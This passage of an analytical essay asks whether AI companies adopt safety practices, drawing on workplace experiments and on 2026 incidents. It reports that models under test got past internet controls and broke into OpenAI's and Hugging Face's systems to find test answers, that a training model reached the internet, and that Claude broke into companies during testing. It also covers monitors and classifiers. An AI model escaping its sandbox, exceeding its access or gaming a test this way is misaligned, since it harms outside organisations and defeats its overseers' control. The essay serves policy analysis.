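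The payment may not account for all of the adoption, because the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to owners in the paid group, and the payment depended on a demonstration that the owner watched. Some owners may have adopted the die because they saw it work. Either way, the obstacle was inside the firm, and a one-off payment of less than a month's savings removed it in several firms.

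Owners could have made such an offer themselves, but some said they feared that workers would come to expect more payments. Cutters felt it wasn't their place to suggest one. One cutter refused the researchers' money because he expected that his owner would never pay him for the extra panels. He said it was "not worth all the tensions in future". An owner with a reputation for sharing savings might not have needed the researchers' payments.

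An AI developer could have the same problem with a monitor that pauses coding agents. Suppose the company judges engineers on how quickly they finish projects. The engineers lose time whenever the monitor interrupts, and they know better than executives how many interruptions are false alarms. If they say nearly all are false, executives may switch the monitor off without learning that it works. The company could avoid this by extending an engineer's deadline when the monitor delays her work, or by having someone else check a sample of the interruptions.

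### One practice, two kinds of workplace

The football experiment changed what workers earned, whereas Blader, Gartenberg and colleagues (2015), in *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts*, studied an attempt to change only the informal contract. A US trucking company with more than 10,000 drivers had begun a ten-year programme modelled on Toyota's methods. In the first phase, it left pay and driving procedures unchanged and tried to change how people at each site dealt with one another. Drivers ran meetings that managers used to run, and supervisors encouraged them to raise problems and solve them as a group.

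The researchers compared 73 sites, some of which had begun this phase at least three months earlier. Computers in the trucks recorded how far each driver's fuel economy fell short of what the route allowed. After adjusting for differences in routes, drivers and regions, the researchers found the shortfall was 0.2 percentage points smaller at the sites that had begun the programme. Drivers there also let their engines idle less, wasted less fuel and gave more positive answers in a staff survey. The differences in shortfall, idling and wasted fuel all shrank when the researchers adjusted for the survey answers, so better relations may be part of the explanation.

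But this was a pilot study, and the company chose which sites went first. Managers said they had planned the order to save the trainers travel, which would make it close to random. The result is still fragile, because the difference in fuel economy barely met a lenient standard of statistical significance, and the two groups of sites wasted nearly identical amounts of fuel before any adjustment.

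The stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial at the same company, covering 143 sites and about 5,000 drivers. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015) asked whether managers should post drivers' scores where everyone at the site could see them. Some sites posted scores with names, some with employee numbers, and the rest posted none.

Across all sites, the postings had no detectable effect on average, but that average combined two opposite reactions. Posting names reduced the shortfall in fuel economy by 4.5% at sites that had not begun the teamwork programme and increased it by 10.7% at sites that had. Postings with employee numbers made no clear difference at either kind of site. The shortfall averaged only 2–3% of achievable fuel economy, so even the 10.7% increase lowered miles per gallon by only roughly a quarter of 1%. Microeconomic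 Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, a summary of the published version, puts the difference between the two reactions at 15–27% of a standard deviation.

At the teamwork sites, the best drivers reduced their effort the most. Blader and colleagues think these drivers didn't want to make their coworkers look bad. Drivers may also have seen the postings as a sign that managers didn't mean what they said about teamwork. The trial can't fully separate these explanations. The company's managers stopped the postings when they saw the results.

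The researchers randomly assigned the postings but not the teamwork programme, and the sites that had begun the programme were larger. A comparison of 82 more closely matched sites gave similar results on most measures. The harm at the teamwork sites is better established than the benefit elsewhere, which was not always statistically significant. The main analysis covers only the first month of postings, and drivers might have got used to them after that.

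For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a public ranking of teams by the number of unresolved faults in their models. The ranking might speed up repairs where teams already compete, but it could discourage people from recording faults where leaders have promised to treat them as a shared problem. A developer that copied a rival's ranking exactly could therefore get the opposite result.

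### Safety committees in Bangladeshi clothing factories

Better driving saves a trucking company money, but many factory owners in Bangladesh didn't want the safety committees studied in the next experiment. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 garment workers, the government required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the state did little to enforce the law.

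*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial with 29 foreign clothing buyers that had promised to enforce labour law themselves. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In about half of the factories, chosen at random, the buyers trained four members of each factory's committee for two days, approved an action plan and monitored the committee for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to comply could lose all 29 buyers as customers. The remaining factories joined the programme after the study.

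At the start, all but one of the factories formally had a committee, but 10% of these committees had never met and another 16% had met only once. Three to four months into the programme, 56% of participating committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Although the buyers monitored closely, Boudreau found 13 factories where the buyers' files recorded a risk assessment that the committee had not done. In a few, managers had done the work without the committee, and in a couple the factory had falsified the record.

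Safety improved modestly, by 0.16 standard deviations on an index that combined an independent inspection with measures such as workers' knowledge of safety. For instance, more workers wore protective equipment and used machines with proper guards. Visits to the factory clinic fell by about 15% in the 62 factories with usable records, though this result is only suggestive. Wages and employment did not measurably change, and Boudreau could rule out a fall in productivity of more than about 3%.

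Officially recorded injuries, however, rose by about a quarter. The increase came from minor injuries and could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with workers feeling freer to report them. Workers in these factories were also more willing to tell the researchers about accidents. An AI developer that opens a channel for staff concerns may likewise record more incidents in the first few months, and an executive who judged the channel by that number might close it when it was starting to work.

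The committees seem to have worked mainly by passing on information. They met about 50% more often than the others, and their minutes were longer and focused more on decisions. Boudreau found little sign that workers had, on average, gained power over safety policy.

The improvement was concentrated in some of the factories. Boudreau grouped the factories by how often managers had met workers to discuss production before the trial, which she used as a rough measure of good management. She chose this measure partly because, following Gibbons and Henderson, she expected regular contact to build trust and shared understanding.

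| Short-run effect of the programme, in standard deviations | Fewer meetings before the trial | More meetings before the trial | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.08 | +0.36 | 1% |
| Safety | +0.06 | +0.23 | 18% |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.27 | −0.03 | 16% |

The programme clearly improved compliance more in factories where managers already talked with workers. The difference in safety was in the same direction, but chance could easily have produced it. Boudreau had also planned to compare factories by three other characteristics and found this pattern the most convincing of the four, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. Managers who meet workers often may also be more competent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

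In the factories with fewer meetings, workers became less satisfied, but little else changed. Boudreau suggests they may have learned from the failed committee that their employer was unable or unwilling to cooperate, much as workers at General Motors' Trenton plant did when nobody read their suggestions. A practice that depends on trust may therefore do some damage if a company introduces it without intending to follow through.

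Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the factories in the programme still complied better than the others by the same margin. Their advantage in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the other factories had improved too. No worker died in any of the factories during the trial, so it provides no direct evidence about rare disasters such as the one that led to the law.

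### What lasted in Indian textile plants

Some owners don't know that a practice is worth having, so they never try to introduce it and no conflict with their staff arises. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms. The consultants introduced routine practices in areas such as quality control, maintenance and stock-keeping. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not used these practices earlier.

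That explanation is compatible with the one from Sialkot because, as Atkin and colleagues point out, conflicts of interest inside a firm can stop information from reaching its managers. The owners of the football firms also lacked information, even though the die was in their own workshops.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms about nine years after the Indian experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that had received consulting had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the comparison plants. The practices had often spread to other plants within the same firm but seldom to other firms. The most common explanations for dropping a practice included a manager leaving and directors not having enough time.

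These practices were profitable, yet many disappeared when a particular person left or became too busy. An AI safety practice that brings the developer little profit should be at least as fragile. It would be more likely to last if several people understood it and if someone other than the person who started it had the job of checking that it was still being followed.

### Unions and deaths in coal mines

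Experiments rarely cover enough people for long enough to measure effects on deaths, so researchers have to compare workplaces that already differ in how much say their staff have. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Union mines had substantially fewer deaths and traumatic injuries after adjusting for differences such as size, but they reported more injuries in total.

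The second result is consistent with the first and follows the same pattern as in the Bangladeshi factories. A miner who fears punishment can keep quiet about a strained back, but a broken leg or a death is hard to hide. Boudreau cites research by Morantz and Mas that found workers report fewer injuries when they are more likely to be punished for reporting them. A count of minor injuries can therefore make a workplace with frightened staff look safer than one where people speak freely.

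The lower number of deaths in unionised mines doesn't prove that unions prevented deaths, because unions aren't randomly assigned to mines. Miners may be more likely to organise where the work is dangerous, which would make unions look less effective than they are. Or unions may survive mostly in large, profitable mines that can afford better equipment, which would exaggerate their effect. Researchers can adjust for a mine's size, but not for everything experienced miners notice about the condition of its roof. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no evidence that unions made mines safer, so the relationship may also depend on the period.

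Studies of AI companies would have similar selection problems. A developer with cautious founders might attract outspoken staff and test its models thoroughly, even if the staff's opinions had no effect on the testing. A developer that has just had a serious incident might set up a reporting channel in response, so channels could be correlated with incidents they did not cause.

Giving staff a formal position doesn't always change much either. Boudreau notes that two studies of changes in European law on workers' seats on company boards found very limited effects on firms or workers. These findings are a reason to doubt that representation alone would make an AI developer safer, though the studies were not mainly about accidents and a board seat is far removed from daily work in a factory.

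### Which findings carry over to AI developers

The die and the textile practices paid for themselves, and saving fuel benefits a trucking company, so the people in charge had good reason to want all of them once they had the facts and their staff's cooperation. These studies are therefore relevant to AI safety practices that save a developer more than they cost. They are much less relevant to a test that protects only outsiders, because executives might cancel it even if engineers were willing to run it.

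The safety committees are a better comparison for practices that leaders don't want. Factory owners had resisted the committees, which brought no clear financial gain. The threat of losing customers moved the owners to act, but even that achieved little where managers seldom talked with workers. If the same holds for AI, outside pressure and good relations inside a developer would each have more effect when combined with the other. The evidence for this combined effect is reasonably good for compliance but weak for safety itself. AI developers' staff would also often be protecting strangers, whereas the garment workers were protecting themselves.

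AI researchers are much harder to replace than football cutters or drivers, and they earn far more. A month's salary might not persuade someone whose shares could be worth millions if the company wins. But it should be harder to get honest information from experts. The owner in Sialkot could watch a cutter for three minutes and count the pieces, while an executive can't check that quickly whether a tester's doubts about a model are justified. Employees can also be biased in favor of a practice. A safety team that gains staff and status from every new test has a reason to exaggerate the tests' value, and leaders who suspect this may ignore true warnings.

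The most serious gap in the evidence is about competition on speed. None of the experiments varied deadline pressure, so they can't show whether people keep up a practice when it would delay a launch. The prediction that leaders are more likely to break their promises in a race therefore remains untested. The football-makers sold in competitive export markets, but the typical firm needed only 20 days of cutting a month even at full capacity, so a slower die didn't make orders late. Neither the trucking company nor the clothing factories stood to lose a market by finishing a few weeks behind a rival.

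Two findings should hold despite these differences. First, workers can quietly block a practice that would leave them worse off, because leaders rely on them to learn whether it works. This requires only that workers know something leaders don't and that their interests conflict, and a race would probably worsen the conflict. Second, a practice can exist on paper, and even in an inspector's files, without anyone carrying it out. Time pressure gives people more reason to fill in the form and skip the work.

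It is less certain that the effect of a practice depends on the informal contract around it. The trucking trial is good evidence that this can happen, but it comes from one company, and driving a truck economically has little in common with reporting a fault in a model. The effect sizes shouldn't carry over to AI developers at all. The finding that safety committees cost the factories almost nothing shouldn't carry over either, because no factory had to stop its production line for two weeks while a competitor kept going.

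## Do the cost and competition premises hold in AI companies?

The experiments in workshops, trucking depots and clothing factories could not show whether people keep up a safety practice when it would delay a launch. Since July 2026, AI companies have provided some evidence on this, most of it from OpenAI. That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, mainly to look for answers to the test. The incident and OpenAI's response bear on every premise of the argument.

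### What the practices cost

Safety practices have immediate costs, but some of these have fallen quickly. The clearest case is the classifier, a filter that checks users' requests and a model's answers and blocks dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an early version that added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Anthropic's model and made it refuse another 0.38% of users' requests. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that cut the extra computing power to about 1% and the refusals to 0.05%. Much of the saving came from running a check that uses very little computing power on every exchange, and a more demanding one only on exchanges that looked suspicious.

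Monitoring a company's own models takes more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to give up about a sixth of the monitored work to make room for that monitoring. OpenAI's system also starts with detectors that use little computing power and passes suspicious activity to ones that use more, so the computing power it needs may fall, as it did for Anthropic's filters. The total could still rise if the company monitors more of what its models do.

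Safeguards can also make the product worse. Before launching its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI warned customers that extra safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users can review a paused action and continue, but for companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, which presumably cost it some sales.

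Delays are harder to quantify. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers reviewed research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and moved many to more isolated systems. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures.

Much of this went to repairs, though, and prevention might have taken fewer resources. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it had not switched them on for the internal tests. If monitoring adds 20% to a project's computing power, two weeks of halted work wastes as much computing power as ten weeks of monitoring would have used (14 / 0.2 = 70 days).

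That comparison probably makes monitoring look like better value than it is, because chips that stop training one model can do other work, and OpenAI would have had to monitor many projects in which nothing went wrong. But a halt also delays work by weeks, and extra chips can't recover that time. DuPont's plants similarly saved money on planned maintenance and then paid for breakdowns.

The cost premise holds, with a qualification. Safety practices do impose costs up front, but engineers can reduce the computing power they require. Engineers have had less obvious success reducing delays, which put a company at a disadvantage in a race. Companies also publish these figures themselves, and may understate them to look efficient or overstate them to look willing to make sacrifices.

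### Whether the benefits are late and invisible

In the Hugging Face case, the harm came within days, so a manager who expected to leave in two years would still have been there to deal with it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in early July after a repair, the models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and an alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July.

The incident also gave OpenAI a way to measure what its safeguards achieve. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, so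 Astra's result doesn't guarantee that it will behave well elsewhere. Still, a safety team can show the drop from 56% to zero to the people who set its budget, and most prevention doesn't produce a result like that.

OpenAI later had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training on 1 October. One flaw was in a widely used data compression tool, so software makers outside OpenAI benefited too.

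Visible harm seems to speed adoption. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but a research model reached the internet again in September. OpenAI then barred internet access before it resumed training its most advanced models in October. Both companies could have cut off access a year earlier but did so only after incidents of their own.

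This pattern fits the premise better than it may seem to, because companies that could already see the benefits of prevention wouldn't need an accident to persuade them. The incidents showed OpenAI and Anthropic those benefits, and both companies changed their practices within weeks or months.

Less harmful incidents had already given OpenAI warning. In late May, a team there saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July, heavy activity by such agents caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant the messages were, so security staff fixed the faults they knew about and the tests resumed. A company can learn from near misses only if someone connects them, and here the evidence existed for about six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face.

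Companies have also acted before any harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. This is the best evidence against the premise, since the benefit of such a safeguard is about as uncertain and hard to observe as any. The test results apparently gave managers something concrete to respond to.

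It is less clear how far OpenAI considered losses to outsiders. Hugging Face suffered most of the direct damage, while OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that cared only about direct damage to its own business might have patched the vulnerability and kept training. But OpenAI also had reasons to worry about itself, because the models had gained full control of one of its research clusters, and a company whose models break into other firms can expect lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

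The incidents also drew attention to the danger of agents escaping the environments they work in, but they provide little evidence about whether a spy could copy a model's weights. A company could respond well to everything that went wrong in 2026 and still neglect practices whose failures nobody has seen yet.

### Whether rivals make companies hurry

There are documented cases of AI companies rushing releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made its testing faster. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, about three weeks later.

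Both cases are weak evidence, because good automated tests can check more in a few days than people could in a month, and Google could have finished its tests on time and been late only with the paperwork. Pressure from rivals could explain both cases, but a company might also rush to meet its own deadline.

AI developers are under financial pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they must justify with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. Developers have to earn a profit on that spending, and customers can leave for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which may be cheaper to run.

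Heavy spending makes a delay more expensive even without a rival, because a company that has committed to paying for chips must do so whether or not it has a new product to sell. Going public adds pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. There is some reason to worry about this, because American firms that narrowly met such forecasts had more workplace injuries, as an earlier section described. But a listed company also has more to lose from a public failure, and Mills notes that companies could face civil or even criminal liability for unsafe products.

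Companies' own policies provide more direct evidence that they worry about rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Chief executives' statements suggest the same worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed. If they thought a delay wouldn't hurt their companies, each could have slowed down without asking the others. They may also hope that a general slowdown would preserve their companies' lead over smaller rivals.

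OpenAI's actions in August are harder to reconcile with a race in which every week counts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities and slowed the model's development. It released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Some of those weeks would have gone into ordinary preparation anyway, so the slowdown may have delayed the release by less than 27 days.

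The Astra delay could mean that a delay of a few weeks rarely changes which company leads, in which case the competition premise is weak. It could also mean that OpenAI felt far enough ahead to wait. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more care when its lead is larger, so a pause by a leading company is no evidence that a company one week behind would pause too. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many customers OpenAI lost to rivals during the delay, or how a company in third place behaves when it finds a similar problem.

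Current evidence suggests that leading companies believe delay puts them at some disadvantage, but it is uncertain how often a few weeks decide who wins. The belief alone could lead them to cut tests. Structural biologists hurried their work because they believed losing a race would hurt them, although losing did them little harm.

### How much companies have adopted

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most comprehensive comparison of AI companies' safety practices. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for a safety framework was a B−. No company scored above a C− for its efforts to prevent catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to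 fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

The grades are experts' opinions, based mostly on public documents. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, and the experts' marks were then averaged. Four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so their low marks may partly reflect their failure to respond. Mistral says the index doesn't suit a company that lets users download and modify its models. An F is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders have little reason to trust a company than that the company does nothing about safety.

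The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response to it. One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. But companies can evidently do more than their policies require, as well as less. Within six weeks of that article, OpenAI had paused training on its own, although the institute had listed it among the companies that had weakened their promises to do so.

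The previous index had also found a gap between public commitments and practice, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration, using what the companies had disclosed. The average was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Part of that low average must be due to secrecy, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures in public.

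The number of safety staff is another rough measure. A Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, for an estimate. According to the column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

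OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that far more people than the 119 counted work daily on reducing AI risks, because it spreads that work across all its main teams. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds secure research systems may do more to prevent an accident than somebody with "safety" in their job title, and a search of public profiles would probably miss her. But Glass.ai also counted generously in some ways, including temporary fellows and outsiders in bug bounty programs.

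Even if the true number were three times as high, only about one employee in ten would work mainly on safety. But experts haven't agreed on how many would be enough. A headcount also can't show whether those people have enough computing power or whether anyone would move a launch date because of their findings.

### Safeguards missing from internal use

In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that unreleased models inside AI companies often haven't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not identify a particular one. Chan had just led a paper on the automation of AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

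The companies' own admissions are better evidence than the general complaint. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during testing.

Companies have a legitimate reason to leave some safeguards off during tests. If a classifier refuses every request, a company can't learn how well a model can attack computers, and OpenAI gave this kind of explanation. But a monitor that watches the model and raises an alarm need not interfere with the test. Cost and habit are more plausible explanations for leaving out monitoring, because companies had built their strongest protections around customers.

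That fits METR's argument, from the first section, that developers have tied safety too closely to public release. If OpenAI is right that its public safeguards would have stopped the incident, the gap was strictly one of adoption, because OpenAI had the tools but had not applied them where its most capable models were working with the fewest restrictions.

### Models and training runs that companies held back

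OpenAI has confirmed the two-week training pause mentioned in the first section. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons. OpenAI says some research continued under stricter controls.

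In September, a model in training reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and said it would not resume training that model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements slow releases.

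| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | To secure its research systems and widen monitoring |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | To meet new safety and security requirements |
| Astra | Slower development from 7 August, release on 3 September | Possible, and later confirmed, critical cyber capability |
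| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Length not given | It needed more time to meet safety standards |

Anthropic has also held models back. In April 2026 it released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model could expose security flaws to criminals, and it had no plan to release the stronger Model 2 described in the first section. Withholding a model from the public is weaker evidence of care than stopping a training run, because the company can still use the model internally and may keep much of the advantage.

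The delay to Astra is better evidence about routine practice than the pauses that followed accidents. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had already committed in its framework to pausing development when a model reached the critical level. OpenAI therefore delayed an important product because of a written policy, which is what the fourth stage of adoption requires.

This is limited evidence because OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached the threshold and when its safeguards were good enough. It announced the second decision two days before the release. The company was also under unusual scrutiny because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but that the incident had made the work more urgent. It is hard to know whether the same policy would have delayed Astra without that scrutiny.

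The September incident tested one of the new practices within weeks. In August, OpenAI had said that when its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run failed to stop automatically, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. If the alert was highest-priority, the company missed its deadline by more than an hour and a half.

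By the stages in the first section, OpenAI had announced and staffed the practice but had not yet carried it out as described. The monitor still did better than in July, when agents had been inside another company's systems for about a week before an alert prompted anyone to investigate. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring and says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes by late October.

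### Why outsiders can barely measure adoption

Checking whether a company had adopted a testing requirement would take at least three dates for each model: when employees first got it, when the testers finished, and when the reviewers approved it. In the hypothetical 1 June launch, those dates would show that the company had broken its policy. Outsiders often know only the public launch date. They would also need to know which launches were behind schedule.

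Brundage and colleagues explain that publishing more documents would not solve this because many details, such as how a company protects its weights, are confidential for good reasons, and others take an expert to interpret. When companies publish test results, they rarely state the exact test conditions or whether they softened or left out bad findings. Outside groups sometimes get more access, but usually under private contracts, and the developer can influence when they look, what they look at and what they publish.

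Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, according to how much an auditor must take on trust. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and are mostly limited to judging a single system. Brundage and colleagues consider the next level a realistic goal for leading developers in the near future. Auditors at that level would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Even a sound audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies often change their models and the software around them.

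Incident counts don't reliably show which companies are safer, because they depend on how thoroughly each company looks. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past behaviour, and its findings have led it to write to more than 100 organisations. A company that never did such a review would have nothing to report and could look safer. Injury counts in unionised coal mines were misleading in the same way.

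Companies also choose what to announce, and they have reason to publicize a pause in training and to keep quiet about cutting a test from two weeks to four days. Journalists have the opposite bias, because a leak about rushed testing is more newsworthy than a test that finished on time. Companies and journalists have documented a handful of cases on each side well, but they have not shown how many launches testing threatened to delay, or in what share of those the company finished the tests anyway.

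## Do leaders and staff of AI companies trust each other enough?

Employees can see things about a launch that outsiders can't, such as whether testing finished before colleagues got access to the model. That knowledge protects people only if employees speak up and leaders respond. The informal contract described earlier makes this more likely if both sides value their future dealings, staff believe what leaders promise, everyone understands the promise the same way, and somebody notices and punishes a breach. Nearly all the evidence on whether AI companies meet these conditions comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

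### How long they expect to work together

In the earlier example of a promise to a safety team, leaders in a race kept their word only if the chance that the relationship would end was below about 14% a year. Real turnover is close to that. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. That means losing roughly 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of recruits a year. The 14% limit came from invented payoffs, so it matters little which side of it a company falls on. But if the ranking still holds, leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have more to gain from keeping their word than leaders at OpenAI and Meta.

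Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, agrees that few people leave Anthropic, where he led an internal research infrastructure team until about August 2026. He calls himself an early employee, although he joined in October 2024, more than three years after the company was founded. Most of his former colleagues must have joined even later. If a company doubles its staff every year, at most a quarter of its employees were there two years ago. The others never saw how leaders behaved in earlier conflicts and know the old promises only secondhand.

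Reorganisations have a similar effect, because a tester who gets a new manager has to find out again which promises will be kept. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI (Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October). Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, and half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

Expectations about AI could shorten the working relationship between leaders and staff more than resignations do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the company's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. At Anthropic, 58% of staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027, according to thezvi's *AI #191*. People who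 think AI will soon do most research have less reason to protect a working relationship that they might otherwise need in 2032.

Suppose leaders see an even chance that AI will make their safety team unnecessary within two years. That is a 29% chance each year, which in the earlier example would be enough to make them break the promise even without a close rival. An even chance within five years is a 13% chance each year, which is just low enough for them to keep the promise in a race, but only if nobody leaves for any other reason.

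The example had one major launch a year, but AI companies now release models every few months. With four launches a year and the same payoffs at each, a two-year horizon means only an 8% chance that the relationship ends before the next launch. Leaders who cut the testers' time in March would need their help again in June. Frequent launches can therefore make promises worth keeping even when nobody plans far ahead.

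This stops working at a launch that leaders expect to be decisive. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive told employees about a scenario in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A leader who believed that the next model would settle the race would have much to gain by rushing it, and would expect few later launches at which staff could retaliate. The informal contract would be weakest at the launch where a mistake could do the most harm. Leaders might still be restrained by their own fear of a disaster that would hurt them too.

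### Shares and scarce skills

Shares give staff a reason to stay. Anthropic's employees have to work there for six months before they own any of their shares outright. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, left after four months and got no shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.3 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, so an employee who owned a millionth of the company would have had shares worth $1.3 million.

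The same shares give staff a financial reason to favor speed. If a delay lowered the company's value by 1%, that employee would lose $13,000. Some would gladly lose much more. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. It is unclear how many of his colleagues feel the same. A listing may also make staff freer to leave, because they could sell their shares.

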